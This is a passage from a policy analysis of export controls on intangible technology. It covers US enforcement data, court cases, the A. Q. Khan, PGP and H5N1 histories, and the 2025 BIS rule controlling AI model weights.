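A search limited to export-control charges can also miss transfers, because prosecutors sometimes use other laws. The technology in Li's case went to China, but he was convicted of possessing trade secrets. Prosecutors also used trade-secret and economic espionage law against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied files about AI computing.

The administrative total is even less informative about know-how. Of the 53 actions, 29 barred people with earlier convictions from exporting, and 13 were temporary orders, mostly against Russian airlines. Only 11 were settlements, and Cadence's was the only one that mentioned technology. Yet Cadence accounts for 88 per cent of the civil penalties and 93 per cent of the criminal fines that year. Know-how is a minor part of BIS's work by number of cases, and it dominated the year's penalties because of a single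 company, which had also exported hardware.

BIS reports that penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, and it credits the administration's focus on strong enforcement. But the total can change enormously when just one or two investigations finish. Indictments, which are less sensitive to this, rose from 112 to 162, though even that rise may only reflect BIS's greater effort.

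BIS also sent 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025, about four for every conviction or administrative action. It doesn't publish the letters in its report or say how many concerned technology. If a tenth did, they would outnumber the year's published know-how cases by about ten to one. As in Britain, prosecutions therefore show only part of what officials know.

### Cases outside the United States

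Court records from outside the United States are scarce. Bauer and Bromley found no EU prosecutions for intangible transfers up to 2019, so there is no set of German or Dutch cases to compare with the American one. The best-known Dutch case, A. Q. Khan's removal of centrifuge designs in the 1970s, predates the modern rules.

Héau and Brockmann collected 22 missile-related cases to broaden the evidence. They chose four to study closely: 3D Systems, a professor whom Norway expelled, a rocket company with a foreign investor, and an American who exported aeronautics software. They looked for well-documented cases and tried to vary the countries and types of exporter. Their selection helps explain how violations occur, but it can't show which kind is most common.

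The Norwegian case shows how hard it is to classify research. Hamid Reza Karimi, an Iranian-German professor at the University of Agder, supervised a Chinese doctoral student, Hu Xiaoxiang. They had written five articles with Chinese colleagues on the control of hypersonic aircraft, and Hu had disclosed this work when he applied for a Norwegian residence permit. Norway expelled both men in January 2015. Hu's affiliation with a missile research centre linked to the Chinese military emerged later.

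The Oslo District Court overturned the expulsions in September 2015 because it considered the work basic scientific research. The government appealed successfully in Karimi's case. The appeal court held that the research was applied because it had a specific military use, and that doctoral supervision draws on expertise that is not publicly available. It considered the collaboration itself, not the published articles, to be the illegal transfer.

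The judgment takes into account that tacit knowledge passes between people who work together. It also means that researchers could publish a paper legally and still break the law in the conversations that produced it. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same work, some of the court documents remain confidential, and it is still unclear whether the university or Karimi was the exporter. If judges with the full file disagree, a count of enforcement cases will depend partly on which court hears the last appeal.

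Norway used immigration law against Karimi, and the United States used investment screening in the case of Firefly, which builds small launch vehicles. US officials asked Noosphere, the investor, to sell its stake in Firefly because of the risk that an owner might gain access to missile-related technology. They did not need to wait for a violation. The fourth case, in which Jonathan Soong supplied specialised aeronautics software to a Chinese university through an intermediary, is closer to an ordinary export offence.

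From the wider collection, Héau and Brockmann developed a typology that matches each kind of violation with the compliance problem behind it. These problems differ considerably across the cases described here. 3D Systems had labelled its files poorly, so software that blocks attachments marked as controlled would have missed many of them. Karimi faced an unclear line between basic and applied research, which no access log could have resolved. Soong's intermediary concealed the link to a university, which better customer checks might have exposed. More inspections would probably help with only some of these problems.

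### Accusations that failed

Investigators also sometimes accuse people wrongly. In May 2015 FBI agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, the chairman of the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, alleging that he had sent Chinese colleagues the design of a pocket heater, a device for making thin superconducting films, after promising its American owner not to share it. Other physicists, including an inventor of the heater, then explained that the drawings in his emails showed a different device. Prosecutors dropped the case that September.

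The mistake in Xi's case was technical. In Roth's trial, a Defense Department witness explained to the jury why the reports were controlled, but nobody with equivalent knowledge seems to have examined Xi's emails properly before the arrest. The studies of customs work suggest that officials who cannot recognise a controlled drawing will miss violations, but they can also mistake a harmless drawing for a controlled one.

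Three years later the Justice Department started the China Initiative, which gave priority to economic espionage, trade-secret theft and related offences connected with China. In one of its serious cases, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in November 2021 of conspiring to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. But prosecutors also brought a series of cases against academics for failing to disclose Chinese positions or funding, and several collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, where Roth had taught, in September 2021 after his first trial ended without a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT who, like Hu, had faced no export-control charge.

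In 2021, MIT Technology Review compiled its own list of 77 cases brought under the initiative. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of those charged had been convicted. Some defendants were abroad and others were still awaiting trial, so the low conviction figure does not mean that the rest were innocent. The failed cases against academics are stronger evidence of a problem with the initiative, because those defendants were in the United States and the government had the opportunity to prove its accusations.

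Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said the department had acted from genuine national security concerns and he had found no sign of prejudice in its decisions, but he accepted that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. The department kept prosecuting cases involving the Chinese government. Olsen's defence is reasonable for cases such as Xu's, and a high share of defendants with Chinese heritage doesn't by itself prove bias when a programme looks for links to China. But his review was the department's assessment of its own work, and charging the wrong person is just as harmful when prosecutors have good motives.

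A wider search would produce some false accusations even if every investigator were fair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 10,000 researchers have illegally passed on controlled know-how, and that a screening method flags 80 per cent of the offenders and 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 40 offenders and 199 others, so about five of every six people flagged would be innocent. Careful investigation could clear most of the innocent, but it would need technical experts, who are scarce. If officials screened only researchers with ties to one country, nearly all the people wrongly flagged would be from that group.

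After 2022 the Justice Department put cases about researchers' grant disclosures under closer central supervision and said it would consider civil or administrative remedies instead of prosecution. This should make another mistaken charge less likely. It also means more of the cases officials know about will be missing from the criminal totals.

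## Historical cases: centrifuge designs, encryption code and an influenza paper

Enough is public about some older cases for outsiders to see what the authorities missed and how much it mattered. Three of the best documented concern uranium centrifuges, encryption software and an influenza virus. In each case, officials knew fairly early about the transfer or had strong grounds to suspect it, so poor detection cannot fully explain what followed.

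### The centrifuge designs

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, and operators draw off gas slightly richer in the lighter atoms. Most reactors and many bombs need uranium enriched in those lighter atoms. In the 1970s Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, was developing some of the world's best centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Leuven, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, in 1972.

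Khan's employer, FDO, gave him much of his access. According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2004), an archive on the Dutch nuclear industry, FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, later listed the reports that Khan or his wife had translated. A handwritten list of Khan's centrifuge assignments includes translating reports on an advanced design, the 4M, from 1975. Translation required close reading, and colleagues would hardly have been surprised to see secret papers on his desk. Boer, van der Keur and colleagues (2004), in *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*, also blame weak security and help from former teachers and colleagues, some of whom didn't realise what they were helping with.

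There were warnings about Khan before he left for Pakistan in late 1975. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that officials at Urenco's plant in Almelo asked FDO to take him back to Amsterdam, where he joined a department that had no dealings with the plant. The Dutch security service, the BVD, opened an inquiry and heard from neighbours that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often came to his house, but he left before the inquiry had got far.

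Frits Veerman, who worked with Khan at FDO, had become suspicious too. In *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article from the Dutch Socialist Party (SP), he recalls being held in an Amsterdam prison and questioned for three days. He had letters that supported his story, and he says he was told to burn them and keep quiet. This is Veerman's own account, in an article hostile to the government. If it is right, the authorities treated a whistleblower as a suspect, although an enforcement system needs such people.

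| Date | What had become known | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | Signs that Khan was a security risk | FDO, the Almelo plant and the BVD |
| 1978 | Pakistan might be buying centrifuge equipment | A British MP, who asked officials about it |
| Early 1979 | Khan had worked on Urenco's centrifuges | The public, through the German broadcaster ZDF |
| July 1979 | He had been able to copy the 4M technology | Dutch officials |
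| 2003–2004 | Iran and Libya had centrifuges based on Urenco designs | International inspectors |
| 2005 | The Dutch finding of July 1979 | The public |

Urenco's other owners also learned late. In June 1979, the British minister Norman Lamont could tell Parliament only that the Netherlands was conducting a full investigation (Hansard, 1979). The following January, the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the security breaches (Hansard, 1980). The Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, replied that she had received a Dutch report in confidence. The report examined, among other questions, how far the Dutch administration had understood the significance of Khan's activities.

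The Dutch government later published a version of its report that Kernenergie in Nederland calls heavily sanitised. According to this version, the investigators couldn't establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on. For about 25 years, the public had only this reassuring finding. Kernenergie in Nederland recounts that in January 2005 the Dutch radio programme Argos revealed that the secret report had found Khan had been able to copy the 4M technology. The two findings are compatible, since being able to copy the technology doesn't prove that he did.

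Although Khan was suspected of more, prosecutors charged him only with trying to obtain secret information through letters he had sent from Pakistan to former colleagues. In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. Two years later an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons, and prosecutors did not try him again.

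The authorities may have been less interested in convicting Khan than the charge suggests. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites a New York Times report that the CIA twice kept the Dutch from arresting him, once in the late 1970s and once in the 1980s, so that it could watch Pakistan's programme. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, gave a similar account in 2005 but put the first request in 1975. The group also says that Khan visited the Netherlands several times after he left, at least once with the approval of the head of the BVD. These claims surfaced decades later, and the dates conflict. Whether or not they are accurate, one of the most damaging known transfers of nuclear know-how led to no final conviction, although several governments knew about it.

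### What Pakistan still had to buy and learn

Khan brought home designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers, but Pakistan still had to buy much of the equipment the designs required. It bought thousands of hardened steel tubes from a Dutch company, frequency converters from a British one and vacuum equipment from Switzerland. Intelligence agents from several countries eventually pieced the purchases together, according to Time. That exposed the programme, although nobody had seen Khan take the documents it relied on.

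Pakistan produced its first highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, at least five years after Khan's return, and it needed parts for much longer. Arms Control Wonk (2006), an arms-control blog, reports that by about 1985 Pakistan had given up its first Urenco design for another. Yet in 2001 Henk Slebos, a Dutch trader who had known Khan since their student days, exported to a Pakistani institute goods that matched the specifications for the first design's bottom bearing. Western officials believed the goods were for centrifuges that Khan was helping other countries set up. A Dutch court acquitted Slebos over the sale because the government had not promptly told him that a catch-all control prohibited it.

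Khan's network had by then become a supplier itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that Iran conceded in November 2003 that it had received centrifuge drawings and components from middlemen. Libya went further and ordered parts for 10,000 machines of a second design, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. This design had rotors made of maraging steel, an extremely strong alloy, instead of aluminium. Large deliveries began in December 2002, and Libya gave up the programme a year later without having enriched uranium on any useful scale. It had little time to try, so this is weak evidence that it lacked the skill. But Libya evidently didn't expect to make the parts itself from the drawings, since it ordered so many of them.

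The network's records had also become digital. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco had made centrifuge equipment for Khan's customers, and at some point began helping the CIA as well. Swiss investigators who seized the family's computers found centrifuge plans and designs for nuclear weapons, including one smaller and more advanced than the design Libya had received on paper. The Swiss government had the files destroyed in 2007 and announced this in 2008. David Albright, an American nuclear analyst, warned that year that other members of the network might have kept copies. The Tinners admitted in 2012 that they had helped Libya's programme, and under a deal with prosecutors they served no further time in prison.

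In 1975 Khan had to work through paper reports in a few offices. Thirty years later, anyone with access to one of the Tinners' computers could have copied the whole collection in an afternoon, so destroying the files in Switzerland did not rule out copies elsewhere. Bromley and Maletta nevertheless conclude from past cases that software and technical data often have a limited effect unless someone also provides knowledge and assistance, and that both kinds of transfer achieve less without controlled goods. They add that it is hard to measure how much each contributes.

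### Skill that documents leave out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took this argument much further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), for which they interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers explained that their computer programs only approximate a nuclear explosion, and that a newcomer needs years of work beside experienced colleagues to judge when to trust the results. Test explosions had been the main check on that judgement.

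If designing a weapon depends on this skill, and the skill passes only from person to person, it can die out. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, a government that stopped testing and let its designers retire without training successors would have to invent much of the bomb again, even if it still had the archives. They called this loss "uninvention". They also pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain took longer to test a bomb than the United States, which had taken about three years without a model to follow. The Soviet Union needed about four years to test a copy of the American plutonium bomb, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a detailed description. Britain needed about five to test its own bomb, even though it had scientists who had worked on the American one at Los Alamos.

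The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bomb also needs plutonium. The first Soviet production reactor started in June 1948 and the test came fourteen months later, so the delay may mostly reflect the time it took to build reactors. An American experiment also points the other way. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore laboratory had three young physicists with no weapons experience design a bomb from public information, and its specialists judged the design credible. But the physicists built nothing, and experienced staff worked out for them how the tests they proposed would turn out.

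The evidence for uninvention is stronger in manufacturing. GAO reported in 2009 that when the United States needed to make more of a classified warhead material called Fogbank, it had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. Engineers eventually recovered the process, after delays and considerable expense. Better records might have prevented part of the loss, so not all of the missing knowledge was tacit.

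For *Restricted Science* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye interviewed scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute who in 2010 created a bacterial cell that ran on a synthetic genome. The scientists' published article mentions in two sentences that they had trouble moving the genome into a cell, but that step had failed for two years, and the scientist responsible had asked to leave the project. One difficulty was that long pieces of DNA break if they are drawn into a pipette too fast. When a colleague sat beside the expert, used the same reagents and copied what she did, the expert got 2,000 successful colonies and the colleague got 20.

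Weapons programmes had similar trouble on a larger scale. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, three Soviet institutes took 20 years to develop an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. Soviet researchers took about five years to scale up production of anthrax and smallpox weapons, even with the strains' designers on the teams. American researchers found that their botulinum toxin lost some potency when released as an aerosol.

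These programmes show that turning a laboratory result into a weapon takes a great deal of work. They are weaker evidence that the laboratory result need not be kept secret, since the Soviet teams eventually succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also cite the drug company Amgen, which could not reproduce 89 per cent of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. A lack of skill may explain some of those failures, but some of the original findings may have been wrong.

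Skill is a weaker barrier when the person who has it moves. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist captured by Soviet forces at the end of the Second World War, helped develop a centrifuge in the Soviet Union and left in 1956 without his notes. He rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, largely from memory, and Urenco's designs descend partly from that work. The technology Khan copied had therefore already crossed a border once in Zippe's memory. Stewart includes the case of the scientist known as "Dr Germ", who studied in Britain before she worked on Iraq's biological weapons. Khan was a trained metallurgist who had spent three years among centrifuge engineers, and a courier with the same papers would have been much less useful to Pakistan.

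Researchers can't always reproduce their work after they move. One who had spent six years in the New York laboratory that synthesised poliovirus could not repeat his work after he went home to Belgium. Some of what he knew apparently depended on that laboratory's materials, routines and technicians. For a government that wants to contain tacit knowledge, the greatest risks are therefore long stays and whole teams moving, and it would have to watch job offers and visits as well as documents.

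### Encryption code

A recipient needs hardly any of this skill to use encryption software. A programmer can compile the source code and run it on an ordinary computer. The United States nevertheless controlled most strong encryption software as a munition under the ITAR until the end of 1996.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. An acquaintance posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or giving a reason. The transfer was easy to detect because anyone could download the program, but a conviction could not have retrieved the copies.

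Zimmermann's supporters then exploited a gap in the rules, which did not restrict printed books. MIT Press published the PGP source code in 1995 in a typeface that scanners could read. For a later version, the developers shipped printed volumes to Europe, where volunteers organised from Norway scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program. The State Department had already applied the same distinction after Philip Karn, an engineer, asked in 1994 whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. It let him export the book but classed a floppy disk containing the same code as a munition.

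Two other Americans challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence. A district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. The court withdrew that opinion in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first.

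Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In 1998 a judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code mainly performs a function and seldom expresses an idea. The Sixth Circuit, which later upheld Roth's conviction, reversed that ruling in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but the government may regulate what the code does if its interest is strong enough. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

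By then the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls, had relaxed them. From 14 January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption products of any strength to customers in most countries after a single technical review. People could post publicly available source code if they notified the government.

According to Bromley and Maletta, programmers and companies had complained for years that the controls endangered computer security, hurt American competitiveness and violated free speech. Free-speech law explains little of the change for commercial products. In January 2000 the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion and the Sixth Circuit had not yet ruled, and both cases concerned source code, whereas most companies sold compiled programs. The litigation probably explains why the new rule was so lenient towards published source code, since the government risked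 losing before the larger panel.

Foreign supply explains why the control had become less useful. In June 1999, a George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. Commercial pressure better explains the timing, because foreign products had been on sale for years while Washington kept its restrictions. Software companies told Congress that they were losing sales, and more than half the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to lift the controls. The new rule suited the companies because it freed retail products, though it kept closer control over some sales to foreign governments. The two causes reinforced each other, because the companies could lose sales only if foreign competitors had products to offer.

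After the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its lists in 2013, objections from the American technology industry led the US government, without a court ruling, to delay its own controls and seek changes to the wording. This makes it more plausible that companies could have won the encryption dispute without Bernstein and Junger, though perhaps not on the same terms for source code.

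While the encryption controls lasted, American companies shipped weakened versions of their browsers abroad, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by one of them in eight days. Most users kept whatever encryption their software came with, so the controls probably left much foreign traffic readable for several years, even though anyone determined to use PGP could get it. The controls also left weak settings in internet software, which researchers were still finding ways to exploit in 2015.

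### The influenza paper

The Dutch licence dispute concerned a paper by Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. He announced its main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any official had asked to see the paper. He said his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The American National Institutes of Health had paid for the work, and Fouchier wanted to publish it in the journal Science.

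*Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes how the dispute continued. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended leaving out some of the methods. It reversed its position in March 2012 after reading a revised manuscript, although a third of its members still opposed publication. The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent the paper abroad. This was the first time a European government had required one for a scientific manuscript.

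The Dutch government's legal reasoning was that bird flu viruses were on the EU control list, as its February letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), explains. In April the government added that the licence requirement also applied to detailed information about developing or producing listed organisms, and that Fouchier's manuscript contained such information. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped to write the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, gives a more practical explanation in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), which is that officials saw an export licence as the only instrument they had.

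CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reports that Fouchier first declared he would never apply for permission to publish a scientific paper. Deliberately exporting without a licence carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied under protest after the government held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts on 23 April, and he received the licence on 27 April. The responsible junior minister, Bleker (2012), gives only two considerations in his letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*: the American board's favourable advice and the American government's decision to follow it.

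The Erasmus Medical Centre objected that it should not have needed a licence. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and the centre went to court, citing the exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he had only wanted to understand how the virus spreads between mammals and that his methods were already well known.

On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It reasoned that courts should read the exemptions narrowly because preventing proliferation was a priority of the EU regulation. It found that the paper went beyond known methods by identifying the genetic changes that let the virus spread, and it took *Science*'s interest in publishing the paper as a sign that it contained something new. The court also considered making the virus airborne a practical goal, and held that scientists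 cannot decide for themselves whether their research is basic. Fouchier had weakened his case by describing the work inconsistently. Van der Bruggen told The Trench, in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, that Fouchier called the work fundamental in some settings and in others described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

The Amsterdam appeal court annulled this ruling in June or July 2015 (accounts differ). It held that Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, so he had suffered no damage for a court to remedy, and the district court should not have ruled on the substance. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic, whether the methods were in the public domain, or whether the government could demand a licence for a manuscript.

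According to The Trench, the Dutch government believed the proceedings had vindicated its approach. That reads too much into a procedural ruling, which also annulled the only judgment in the government's favour. Van der Bruggen expected most people to keep assuming they needed a licence, and thought a scientist who objected should go to court before applying. But a journal is unlikely to hold a paper for the several years a court case can take, so scientists have a strong reason to apply and leave the legal question unresolved.

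The dispute also showed how much the control depended on the list. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* quotes Fouchier as saying that H7N9, another dangerous bird flu, was not on the list, so he did not expect the ruling to affect his plans for similar research on that virus. By September 2012 the Dutch government had admitted that it had no policy for dual-use research at the stage of application, experiment or publication. It also had no complete list of places in the country that held dangerous pathogens.

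Opinions differ on how much the published paper would help an attacker. The government had told parliament that the research showed the virus was relatively easy to alter. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye think the fear is exaggerated because a methods section leaves out hands-on laboratory skills. They also criticise the American board for not interviewing the people who had done the laboratory work. But Enemark makes a fair point that a paper that collects scattered methods in one place saves readers time and reduces the skill they need, even if each method was already public.

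Enemark proposes a permit to send the full findings only to named scientists who need them. Under EU rules the Dutch could either allow publication or forbid it, and such a permit would have given them a middle option. It would suit a case in which a few dozen laboratories could use the details to track the virus. But the plan would also give the findings to diplomats of every state in the Biological Weapons Convention, so it might keep the findings from amateurs for a while, though not from governments.

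### Comparing the cases

| Case | How much could be written down | Who held it | Scarce equipment still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges | The designs, but only part of the skill of building and running them | Staff of a few companies and laboratories | Yes, including special steel, bearings and frequency converters |
| Encryption | Almost everything | Programmers in dozens of countries | No |
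| H5N1 paper | The mutations and methods, but less of the bench skill | Two main research teams, then reviewers and officials | Partly; a secure laboratory is expensive, but many countries have one |

Equipment seems to have mattered most because it gave governments something to control after the knowledge had left. The Dutch could not retrieve what Khan had learned, but for decades afterwards Pakistan and its customers had to order parts from companies that governments could watch. Export controls on those parts often failed, but they still gave intelligence services evidence and probably delayed the programmes. Using PGP required no later purchase that governments could have stopped. An attacker who read the H5N1 paper would need a laboratory and trained people, but could find ordinary reasons to have both.

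The number of people who held the knowledge mattered more before a transfer. In 1974 Urenco and its contractors could in principle have kept their centrifuge designs from one employee, whereas American officials in the 1990s were trying to withhold encryption code that foreign programmers could write for themselves. For perhaps a few months, only a small group held the H5N1 details, and the Dutch spent part of that time working out which law applied.

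How much of a technology can be written down affects how quickly a recipient can use it. PGP worked on the day it arrived, while Pakistan needed years to put its centrifuge designs to use. Three cases cannot establish how much each factor contributes, especially since encryption and centrifuges differ on all of them. The factors also change over time. In the early 1970s few people outside governments knew much about modern cryptography, and by 1994 Karn could buy working code in a textbook. A control that suits a technology when a handful of laboratories hold it may be out of date within twenty years, so applying the comparison to AI training recipes would require knowing how many people hold them now.

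## Export controls applied to AI models

A foreign rival might want an AI developer's model weights, which it could use immediately, or the developer's training recipe, which is worth much more to a team with experience and scarce equipment. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government tried to control the weights of the largest models, then the use of two specific models, and finally the remote use of chips. None of these measures put training recipes on a control list.

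### What the older lists cover

Some AI work already needed an export licence under existing control lists. Kolja Brockmann, who co-wrote the study of missile cases, argues in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, that an algorithm, a set of training data or a trained model can count as software or technology under those lists. Software needs a licence if a list describes it, or if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required", as the General Technology Note defines that term.

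Suppose a company builds an underwater drone that is on the munitions list and trains a model to recognise submarines by their sound. The basic learning algorithm is probably uncontrolled, because other people use the same one to sort photographs. Raw recordings of the sea are probably uncontrolled too. But once the company has labelled the recordings by class of submarine and matched them to the drone's sensors, the data has few other uses, and the model trained on it has even fewer. Brockmann suggests looking for this increasing specialisation at each stage of development. The approach suits arms makers quite well, since many of them collect and label their own data or commission it.

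The "required" test would hardly ever catch a general-purpose model. If the drone company bought an ordinary language model to help write its navigation software, for instance, the model's developer would not have designed it for drones. A catch-all control could still apply if the developer was supplying a weapons programme, or a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo. Brockmann accepts that governments can't control every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. He would like them to publish guidance on the two tests and to consider new list entries for sensitive systems such as facial recognition.

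The Wassenaar definition of technical data includes the word "models", alongside blueprints and formulae, and Brockmann thinks it could conceivably cover a trained AI model. That is a weak basis for a licence requirement. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, traces the word in the American definition back to at least 1996, long before large language models existed.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

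The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework is mostly about chips, but it also created export control entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. The entry covered any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. BIS chose this threshold because developers had already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, and foreign sources offered similar models.

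The rule explains how to count operations. For a simple network with *N* parameters, each item of training data takes about 2*N* operations to pass forward through the network and 4*N* to pass back while the training program corrects the weights. Training on *D* items therefore takes

*C* = 6*ND*

operations in total. By this formula, a model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion items of data, which for a language model are words or parts of words. Later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task, counted towards the total as well.

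The formula shows why BIS would have had difficulty enforcing the entry. An inspector who found a file of weights on a laptop could estimate *N* from its size. Nothing in the file would give *D*, so the inspector would need the developer's training records to know whether the file was controlled. An expert can at least judge whether a jet engine drawing is controlled by looking at the drawing itself.

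An exporter needed a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for everyone else. A licence exception covered companies from the United States and those 18 places if they met security conditions, so an American developer could have stored its weights in a data centre in Brazil without applying for a licence. The exception did not extend to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS justified the presumption of denial on the grounds that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that anyone could then copy the file again.

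#### Open models and the moving threshold

The entry did not cover published weights, in line with the exclusion for published information. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. A company could therefore have broken the law by emailing its closed weights to one foreign laboratory, but not by posting equivalent weights on the internet.

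BIS also exempted closed models that had fallen behind the best open one, reasoning that nobody would have much reason to steal a weaker model. Officials would estimate how many computing operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. If the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence.

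The threshold would therefore have risen whenever anyone, including a developer in China, released a better open model. This was a sensible response to foreign supply, which had undermined the encryption controls. But the entry did not name the benchmarks for comparing models, so exporters had to rely on guidance from BIS, the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS for a ruling.

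The exemption also had a gap, because its threshold counted training operations without accounting for the efficiency of the training recipe. Suppose a developer has secret methods that are three times as efficient as the best published ones. With 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it could train a model that would take anyone else 6 × 10²⁶, well beyond the best open model in the example. Under the entry's wording, that model would still have been exempt, because its developer had used fewer than 3 × 10²⁶ operations. BIS knew that such methods existed, since it gave "proprietary algorithmic advances" as one reason why closed models were ahead.

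#### Derived models

BIS did not want to control the work of the many people who train open models further, so the entry allowed a certain amount of extra training before a derived model could need a licence. The allowance was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the moving threshold, whichever was higher. With a moving threshold of 3 × 10²⁶, it would have been 7.5 × 10²⁵. BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵, but the entry on the control list is the regulation, so its figure is the better one to use.

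A different counting rule applied when a developer trained one model on another's outputs. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Suppose a developer used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a new model, mostly on answers from a closed model that had taken 8 × 10²⁵ to train. The total would be at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the new model's weights would be controlled even though neither model's own training reached the threshold.

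This was a sensible attempt to count abilities that one model had acquired from another, but it would have been hard to apply to a developer who copied a competitor's model without permission. The developer would rarely know how many operations the competitor had used, and BIS would have had to discover both the copying and the number of operations.

#### Weights trained abroad, foreign staff and the missing recipe

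BIS extended the entry to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American law. It treated the chips as major components of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. A company in India that trained a very large model on American chips would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights to Indonesia, even if no American had worked on the model. Fine-tuning the model later on other chips would not have exempted it.

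To enforce this, BIS would have had to learn of a file transfer between two foreign countries, which leaves no American customs declaration. BIS did warn cloud companies in the United States that they should ask whether a customer planned to export the weights if it had a parent company outside the 18 partners and wanted help training a model covered by the entry. This was probably the most practical part of the control on weights, because a cloud company knows who rents thousands of its chips for months.

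BIS put no new limit on using a model through an app or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. The licence requirement also did not apply to deemed exports to employees of companies from the United States or the 18 partners. An American developer could therefore have given a Chinese engineer in California full access to its weights, much as the 2022 exemption lets a chip company show its designs to Chinese staff.

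The entry covered only a model's weights. BIS did not control the architecture, the training code or the methods of choosing data. Entry 4E001 covers know-how for listed computing equipment and software, but BIS had listed weights as technology, so 4E001 did not cover the know-how for producing them, and neither did any other entry.

BIS concentrated on weights because basic architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, and because somebody who has them still can't train an advanced model without thousands of advanced chips. The second reason is stronger, and the centrifuge case supports it. But it makes control of recipes depend entirely on control of chips. A rival that already has many chips, though fewer than the leading American companies, gains most from a recipe that uses them more efficiently.

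### A rule that nobody enforced

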